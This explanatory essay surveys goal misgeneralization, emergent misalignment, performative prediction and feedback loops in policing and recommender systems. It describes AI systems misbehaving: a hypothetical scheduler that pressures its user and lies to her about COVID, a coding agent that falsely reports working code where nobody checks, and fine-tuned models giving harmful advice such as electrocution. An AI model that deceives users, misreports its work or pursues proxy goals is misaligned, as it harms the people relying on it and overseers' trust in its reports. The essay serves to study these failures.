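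Better tests require information that developers of a general-purpose system may not have, such as what people will use it for. When Wagstaff had the same systems read amounts on cheques, the VGG-like network misread the fewest, but the 5-layer network's mistakes added up to less money. A bank might reasonably prefer the 5-layer network, while a post office would choose the VGG-like one.

Testers also need to know which groups to compare and have data that identify them. Wagstaff suggests that a post office could compare error rates across regions or between urban and rural areas, and weight them by population or by volume of mail. Each choice could favour a different system. Her own test was possible only because Yadav and Bottou had traced each MNIST digit back to its writer, whom the standard dataset did not identify.

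The conditions of use also matter, and success under one condition is poor evidence of success under another. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test was often only weakly related to performance on another. To test a system with a new camera, for example, someone has to think of that camera and obtain pictures from it. A developer who can't do this could at least state which cameras the tests covered.

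Training several models can reveal where the data support more than one answer, even when nobody knows the right answer. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of equally good models was enough to estimate how often such models disagree. In one comparison, a small set gave nearly the same result as about two million models.

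A lender could use this method to find applicants whom one model would refuse and an equally accurate one would accept. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such applicants may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how a developer can also search the equally accurate models for one that discriminates less. But these comparisons cover only the cases in the developer's data. If seasonal workers are missing from the lender's data, the models may disagree about them without anyone noticing.

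Test results may also stop applying when developers retrain a system. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, not about its design or training method. Someone who has checked the couples rule in the resident match doesn't need to check it again until somebody edits it. But a hospital that retrains its model every year has to repeat its tests by camera and patient group each time, even if its patients and training method stay the same.

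## How can a learned system pursue the wrong goal in a new setting?

Suppose Alice gives an assistant program records of her past flight choices so that it can book flights for her. The program scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the highest-scoring one. It learns how much weight to give each feature by searching for weights that would have led to Alice's choices. Shah and colleagues use this example to show how a program can learn the wrong goal from accurate records.

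Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The program happens to find +1, −5 and +2, which favour expensive night flights. The table shows both sets of scores for the two choices in the records, with the flight Alice took listed first each time.

| Occasion | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
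|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest scores to the flights Alice took. Each time, only one flight was non-stop, and she chose it because she dislikes stops, so the records don't show how she feels about price or night flights. Now suppose she is choosing between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 3 and a night flight costing 9. Her own weights score the day flight −3 and the night flight −12, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights score them 3 and 11, so the program books the night flight.

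The records do not fully specify Alice's goal. But the program compares flights as accurately as before, so it can reliably find the one she would like least. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training can go wrong in this way whenever the environment is consistent with two substantially different goals, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Two definitions

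Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. An agent misgeneralizes in this sense if it earns little reward in a new setting although its behaviour there is goal-directed. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the system took. One is that the system is an *agent* pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a *device*, which follows a fixed rule d linking each observation to an action. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or rules under consideration:

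p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(R) × p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(d) × p(τ | d)

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they had built to imitate different failures. One set of paths led straight to where the goal used to be, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Another set imitated a system that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when off it, and for these the probability was 0.07. The formula can separate the two failures in a simple world, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones. In their experiments with trained agents, Langosco and colleagues instead watched what the agents did and proposed a goal that would explain it.

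Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization so that it also covers systems trained without rewards. They call a system *capable* of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a little extra training. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

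The definitions can classify the same behavior differently. For example, a game agent might run past a coin on a high ledge that it could reach only with a kind of jump it never learned and could not learn quickly. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization if the agent runs purposefully to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues would call it a lack of ability, since the agent could not have collected the coin anyway.

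### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

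Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more random placement helped further. An agent that runs right earns as much reward as one that seeks the coin in ordinary levels but less in the altered ones, so the altered levels allow training to correct its behavior.

The coin may have had a little influence on the original agents too, since they missed it less often than a comparison agent that couldn't see it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's rewards, which suggests that it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident.

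This behaviour could be explained by a goal of moving right or a goal of reaching the wall, since either would have led the agent to act the same way in training. To test which explanation fit, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

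In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed a reward.

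A third game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were scarce and collecting every one led to more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

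In the last maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to a red line, which matched the shape, or a yellow gem, which matched the colour. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with both.

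In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained to find one coloured shape usually relied more on shape than colour when they met new objects, so we can't conclude that agents generally prefer colour. The two studies used different objects, colours and training details, and any of these could have caused the difference in results.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also studied what happens when developers train an agent for one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents to find an object such as a red cross, most in two stages with a goal for each. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering 276 pairs of objects.

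The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects fitted a simple ranking, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

Features from the first stage kept their appeal after the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent values an object by adding a number for its colour to a number for its shape, and training raises the value of the goal object to 10 by increasing both numbers equally. After training on a red cross, red is worth 5 and the cross shape 5. The second goal is a red ring. Red already contributes 5, so training has to add only 5 more, which takes red to 7.5 and the ring shape to 2.5. The ring is now worth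 10 and the cross 12.5:

red ring = 7.5 + 2.5 = 10

red cross = 7.5 + 5 = 12.5

This agent would go to the red ring if it were the only object in the maze, so it would pass a test of its latest task. But it would favour the old goal if both objects were present.

Brown and Young found that reversing the two stages could change an agent's preferences significantly. But the effect of order seems modest overall, because a version of their model that left out order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. They also trained each agent only once, with a single kind of network, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends beyond these mazes.

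### The partner who misleads

The changes in these games are to objects and places, but Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed when its partner changed. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that differs from one game to the next. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner that knew the order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow the expert, and to remember the order if the expert left partway through.

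Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and lost more and more reward. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem and explore on its own. But it kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a policy that moves at random.

The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. This time it got stuck near the top of the map, which is ordinary incompetence. An agent that does nothing or wanders at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas one that follows the anti-expert ends well below zero, because its skill takes it efficiently to the wrong places.

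This experiment is the closest of these to the 1996 cases. The mathematics game was designed for children who enjoy competing, and this agent trained only with partners worth following. Both systems were then used with children or partners who behaved differently. But the anti-expert didn't unfairly disadvantage any group of people, so the experiment is not a case of bias.

Suppose a tutoring system learns from schools with well-trained teachers, where the teacher's answer is nearly always right, and it learns to agree with the teacher. In a district that struggles to recruit qualified teachers, it would repeat the teachers' mistakes to their pupils. Those children would get worse lessons because of where they live, even if the system could have worked out the right answers.

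### Where the failure starts

Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction between three objectives to locate the fault in such cases. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, such as a reward. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. The table applies the distinction to two written programs and two learned systems.

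| Case | Ideal objective | Design objective | Revealed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples in the old resident match | A pair of jobs that suits both partners | Place the leading member first, then the other nearby | Same as the design |
| Mathematics game | Teach every pupil | Reward pupils for competing | Same as the design |
| CoinRun | Collect the coin | Reward for reaching the coin | Move right |
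| Partner-following | Visit spheres in the right order | Reward for right visits, penalty for wrong ones | Follow the partner |

In the couples case, the clearinghouse followed its written rule exactly, but the rule didn't match what people wanted. AI safety researchers call this *outer misalignment*. In CoinRun, the reward was right but the agent learned behaviour that departed from it, which they call *inner misalignment*. A bug can also make a written program depart from its design, as happened with the Patriot, but that error was not the skilled pursuit of another goal.

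Developers can tell the two gaps apart by checking how the system scores on its training reward in the new setting. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system with a wrong reward behaves badly and still scores well on that reward. If the system has instead learned the wrong goal, it scores poorly even on the reward it was trained with.

However, this contrast depends on what counts as the specification. Shah and colleagues count only the scoring function, but developers also choose the training levels, and levels with the coin always at the end arguably describe the task incompletely. On that view, CoinRun resembles the first years of the match, when there was no provision for couples. Changing 2 percent of the levels helped a lot without any change to the reward, which gives this view some support. Still, a reader could work out the effects of the leading-member rule on paper, but could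 not tell from the CoinRun levels whether the agent will run to the coin or to the wall.

Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduler shows how hard it can be to tell the gaps apart from outside. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers train an AI system to arrange Alice's social life, which usually means meeting friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic begins, she prefers video calls, but the system keeps booking tables. When she asks for a call, the system reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual restaurant. When she worries about getting ill, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

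At least four systems could have booked that first table. The first is a written program containing the rule "book a restaurant", which was a good rule until circumstances changed. The second is a learned system that earned a reward for each restaurant booking, perhaps because restaurants paid a commission. Both have a faulty design objective. The third might have earned its reward for satisfying Alice and learned to book restaurants because that had always satisfied her. Only the third is an example of goal misgeneralization. The fourth has the right goal but no information about the pandemic.

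Alice's request for a video call rules out the fourth system, which would arrange one. The written program would ignore her or report an error. Only the two learned systems could respond by trying to change her mind, and someone would need to know what the developers rewarded to tell which of the two she has. None of the 1996 examples involves this kind of persuasion. The AIDS program gives outdated advice, but it doesn't argue with a doctor who has read the new research.

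The scheduler could also become biased under any of these descriptions. A restaurant meal during the pandemic is more dangerous for someone with a weak immune system than for a healthy person. If the scheduler pushes all its users towards restaurants, it systematically exposes the vulnerable ones to more harm. This would be emergent bias and, if the third description is right, also goal misgeneralization.

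### Wrong rewards and wrong goals in language models

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" would have fit the training about as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", and the model could have learned the wrong goal.

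Shah and colleagues also report a less interesting explanation. During training, OpenAI told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case the model did what its training rewarded, and the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that people had judged such answers inconsistently, some favouring the harmful answer and others opposing it. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case open. Settling it would require the actual judgements on harmful questions.

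A simpler case involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as "j + o − 6" by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given "6 + 2", it asked for the value of 6 before giving the answer. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known.

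*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language models that carry out tasks on their own, warns that developers' feedback may reward a model for appearing correct instead of succeeding at the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Suppose a coding agent claims that its program works when it doesn't. If reviewers approved such claims in training without checking them, the reward was wrong. But if they caught every false claim in training, and the agent makes them only where nobody checks, it may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

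Recent research has found *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task leads a model to behave badly on unrelated ones. This misalignment emerges from training, whereas emergent bias emerges from use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and others discovered the effect by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves.

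Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to produce the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the behaviour could have become:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

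If a model deceives in 50 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent after, the shift is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and was not clearly related to model size. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same questions with good answers. These models hardly changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the shift, rather than further training itself.

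Some of the change may still be incompetence. Ministral, which had the largest shift, also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests. Every model gave incoherent answers more often, and the researchers excluded those answers from the scores. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because its design prevented their training method from adjusting much of the network. They trained each combination of model and data only once, so they can't show how much the results depend on the random seed.

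Neither "wrong reward" nor "wrong goal" describes emergent misalignment well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as kinds of unintended generalization. But goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, requires correct feedback throughout training, and insecure code is not a correct answer to a request for code. A bad training signal doesn't fully explain the behavior either, since nobody had trained the model to recommend electrocution. The cases closest to goal misgeneralization are those in which the training data look harmless, such as a dataset in which the model professes unpopular tastes like a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

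The evidence for a single wrong goal is also weak. Researchers usually summarise emergent misalignment as the share of a model's answers that are misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models in which both models had the same share, and in 68 percent of the pairs, at least one kind of bad behaviour differed by more than 0.20. If one malicious goal caused all these failures, we would expect the models to fail in more similar ways.

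Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, the questions closest to the data tended to draw the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, using whichever layer of each network gave the strongest correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before harmful training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

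The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the meaning the same, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to length. A few good examples seemed to undo the harm almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make models worse and then better again.

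A CoinRun agent that has learned to run right as a proxy for reaching the coin runs right in every level, wherever the coin is. These language models behave worse on some questions than on others, depending partly on how the training examples were worded. A bad training signal whose effects carry over to questions that resemble the training examples probably explains the results better than a new goal does.

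### Can anyone read a goal off behaviour?

All these descriptions infer a goal from what a system does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such inferences can't be objective. They consider a mouse that runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path fits all three. A further test, such as swapping the cheese for other food, can separate two of these goals, but finer distinctions will always remain. If there is no cheese in the maze, even aimless wandering fits the goal of finding cheese, because no route would have done better.

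The permeable wall in CoinRun is a test of this kind. It ruled out the wall as the actor's goal, but the behavior still fits descriptions other than "move right", such as "move right until the level ends". Shah and colleagues accept part of the objection. By their definition, a system's goals depend on the setting, so its behavior does not reveal a single objective.

This may be enough to predict failures. Someone who believes that the CoinRun agent moves right can predict that it will miss a coin placed halfway along, and can check. The finer distinctions matter in settings where they lead to different actions. An attributed goal is best treated as a hypothesis with a limited range, which one can rely on more as it correctly predicts behavior in more settings.

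Researchers also disagree about how widely to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues extend it to image classifiers, including one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, which they describe as having the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because it is hard to separate such a classifier's capabilities from its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls reliance on a cue like snow *shortcut learning*, a similar problem, and keeps "goal misgeneralization" for systems whose behaviour suggests a shortcut in the reward. The narrower use seems better, because we can already predict the classifier's mistakes from its reliance on snow, and assuming that it has a goal doesn't help us predict anything more.

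Inferring goals and beliefs from behavior is harder with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares them with animals, whose basic drives observers can usually guess. A dog that checks whether anyone is watching before it approaches a plate of food probably wants the food, so observers can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a conversation its statements are its only actions. If it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement to take as its belief.

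Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful if helpfulness serves that objective. But it also calls the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems limited and often anecdotal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that vague concepts and weak experiments lead researchers to read too much into models' behaviour, and that the evidence needs to be stronger before anyone uses it to make decisions about deployment or regulation.

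Another objection is that researchers built many of the examples to fail. Langosco and colleagues changed the maze game so that the cheese always lay in one corner, and Shah and colleagues gave Gopher only examples with two unknowns. CoinRun is less contrived, because the standard game already puts the coin at the end and the researchers altered only the test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their designed examples give little information about how likely the problem is in practice. They list two cases that arose without being designed to fail, the partner-following agent and InstructGPT, but are unsure whether InstructGPT counts.

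Researchers could estimate the risk by taking the many features that stay fixed throughout a system's training, such as the position of the coin or the absence of a pandemic, varying them one at a time, and counting how often the system starts to pursue something else. The count would be more informative if they chose the features before knowing which ones cause trouble. The large study by Domingues and colleagues can't provide this estimate, because researchers already expected all 13 of its datasets to make models misbehave.

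## What happens when a system changes the setting it works in?

In nearly all the cases so far, the change came from outside the system. Doctors learned something new, a bank put its cash machine in an unexpected neighbourhood, or researchers moved a coin. The 1996 definition of emergent bias also describes society changing while the program stays the same. But a system can also cause the change, because people adjust their behaviour to it or because its decisions affect the data it later learns from.

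### Users who adapt to a scheduler

Friedman and Nissenbaum's article contains a hint of this in its discussion of an early time-sharing computer, which many people used at once. A scheduler decided whose job ran next. It gave each new command a short turn and moved any unfinished command to a queue of longer jobs, which ran only when no new commands were waiting. Someone editing a document therefore didn't have to wait behind an hour-long calculation. But on a busy machine the calculation might wait a very long time, and some users learned to stop and restart their long jobs to gain priority.

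The scheduler's rule works well as long as a new command is probably short. But the rule gave people a reason to make long jobs look new, which made apparently new commands less likely to be short. The trick helped users who knew it and hurt those with equally long jobs who didn't.

Dobbe and colleagues treat emergent bias as feedback between a decision maker, such as a police department, and the environment it acts on, such as a city. The decision maker observes the results, may update its model, and acts again, so a bias can grow from one round to the next. They suggest that a learned system in this position is doing reinforcement learning, even if its developers think of it as making predictions.

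Their account leaves out the cash machine, which had no effect on how many of its customers could read, so feedback is better understood as one cause of emergent bias. It needs separate treatment because it undermines retraining, a common remedy. A lender whose applicants have changed can retrain its credit advisor on recent data, but if the advisor caused the change, the retrained version may cause another.

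### Predictions that affect their own accuracy

Suppose the credit advisor rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default, so the prediction helps make itself true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcome they predict.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. Developers should then try to minimise the *performative risk*:

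PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution, so changing θ changes only the predictions. Here it also changes the cases. Retraining takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best model for them:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_current)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data produced by its deployment gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same formulas can describe loans.

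Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have missed a payment in the past. The model predicts that these borrowers will default with probability 0.5 + θ and that the others will default with probability 0.5 − θ. The actual probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is how far each group's probability would be from 0.5 if predictions had no effect, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The table uses μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and a penalty equal to the squared error.

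| Model | θ | Predicted default rate after a missed payment | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Retrained once | 0.120 | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Retrained twice | 0.124 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Stable, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Optimal, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% |

The stable model's predictions match the outcomes, so a check of its accuracy would not reveal that the bank's own interest rates caused 2.5 percentage points of the default rate. The optimal model exaggerates the risk, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 instead of 0.2344. The exaggeration pushes the two groups' default rates further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to drive some of its riskier borrowers into default.

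Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably bowl-shaped and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may never converge. Even a stable model can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest performative risk.

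Predictions can also fail because people react to them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, mentions bank customers who change the financial details a model relies on until the model no longer works. The users of the time-sharing computer did much the same to the scheduler.

The theory assumes that D(θ) depends only on the model in use, so the same model must produce the same data whenever someone deploys it. This excludes shifts with outside causes. The theory also poorly fits systems whose past decisions have lasting effects, such as police software that learns from years of records.

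### Two districts with the same crime rate

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

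Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and start with one record each. If the officer happens to find the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and A now has a two-thirds chance of being patrolled each day. The next recorded crime is therefore twice as likely to come from A. If it does, A's chance rises to three quarters. Nothing moves the districts back towards equality, because a district without a patrol adds no records.

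After ten new records, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so there is a 36 percent chance that at least nine come from the same district. If the officer had chosen where to go by tossing a fair coin, the chance would be about 2 percent.

The shares eventually settle, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills, but they can settle at any value. Ensign and colleagues explain that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and whose shape here depends on the starting counts. With one record each, every share is equally likely. If earlier policing left six records in A and four in B, A's expected share stays at 60 percent however long the officer patrols, even if the two districts are identical. Retraining can't correct this, because a district that gets three quarters of the patrols supplies about three quarters of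 the records, as the model predicts.

The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ. If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. Leaving chance aside, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's, so if both start at one, B needs 9¹¹ records, or about 31 billion, before its share reaches 90 percent. For districts this similar, chance in the first few records matters much more in practice than the difference in crime rates.

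The process is faster when differences are bigger and the system discards old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated districts of Oakland, California, using police records of drug crime and separate estimates of drug use. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first district should get 61 percent of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them in simulations where each record had a 1 percent chance of expiring after every round.

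Reports from residents can weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 66 percent of patrols instead of 61. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If A gets 90 percent of patrols, the department would ignore 90 percent of the incidents officers find in A and 10 percent of those in B. With this correction, the simulated patrols moved towards the right shares.

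These results come from a model and don't show what any police force did. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate and that patrols don't deter it. If patrols do deter crime, officers will find less in the district they visit most, which should weaken the loop. In the model, the crime rates never change, and the system affects only what the police know about them.

### Agents that change their own surroundings

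The software in the urn model goes wrong because its records are misleading. Shah and colleagues describe two simulated agents that cause a distribution shift by becoming good at their task.

The first agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Collecting shields is therefore useful only while there are monsters. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on games of 25 steps, then let it play for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the training games.

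Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters in these longer games. The agent trained on short games then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although training had never rewarded it for picking up a shield. It partly switched to apples, so it had learned something between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step games, which had experienced the world without monsters, played almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

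The second agent gets a point for each tree it cuts down on a 10 by 10 grid, which starts with ten trees. When n trees remain, and n is less than 10, the chance that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With nine trees standing, a new one appears on about 29 percent of steps. With one tree, the figure is about 9 percent, and with none it is one in a million. The best policy is to cut less when trees are scarce.

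This agent learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was clumsy and rarely cut a tree, so the grid was usually full and any improvement in cutting earned more reward. Its experience until then was as consistent with "cut as fast as possible" as with "cut sustainably". As its skill grew, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of the 256 parallel copies of the grid, and its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there for a long time. Eventually it learned to cut sustainably and usually left six to nine trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and never recovered.

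Shah and colleagues count both agents as cases of goal misgeneralization. The second case also shows when a system can learn from the damage it causes. The agent lost its reward when it cleared the trees, and their slow regrowth gave it a chance to learn from the loss. A police department that sends most of its patrols to one of two identical districts gets no comparable warning, because its records keep confirming its choice.

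### Feedback on real platforms

Researchers have trouble measuring feedback on commercial platforms. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) mentions platform restrictions, short observation periods and results that are hard to reproduce. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, had access to an unusually large experiment on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users.

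In spring 2022, the app asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10 percent of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher and its overall use 2.18 percent higher. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign.

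Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, and that it offered more once the reminders produced evidence that they did. Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but it doesn't by itself establish this explanation, because the videos could also have changed users' tastes directly. The size of the effect is also surprising, since only 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

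Other recent evidence on recommenders comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety of what each person consumes shrinks over time with every recommender and dataset tested, as long as the share of choices that follow recommendations stays fixed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* finds that purchases generally concentrate on fewer items, but whether customers become more alike depends on the recommender. Simulations can show that such effects are possible, but not how strong they are on a real platform.

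Language models may create a similar loop, because developers train new versions on text and ratings from people whom earlier versions have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how this could entrench a false belief. A model combines its users' opinions and passes the result back to them, and they treat it as independent evidence, so everyone counts their own opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives the model's. In a group of N, made up of one model and N − 1 users, beliefs fail to converge on the truth if

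(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge could counteract this.

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version of a model. But over the whole period, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage. The models are also old, and something else may have changed at the same time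 as the versions.

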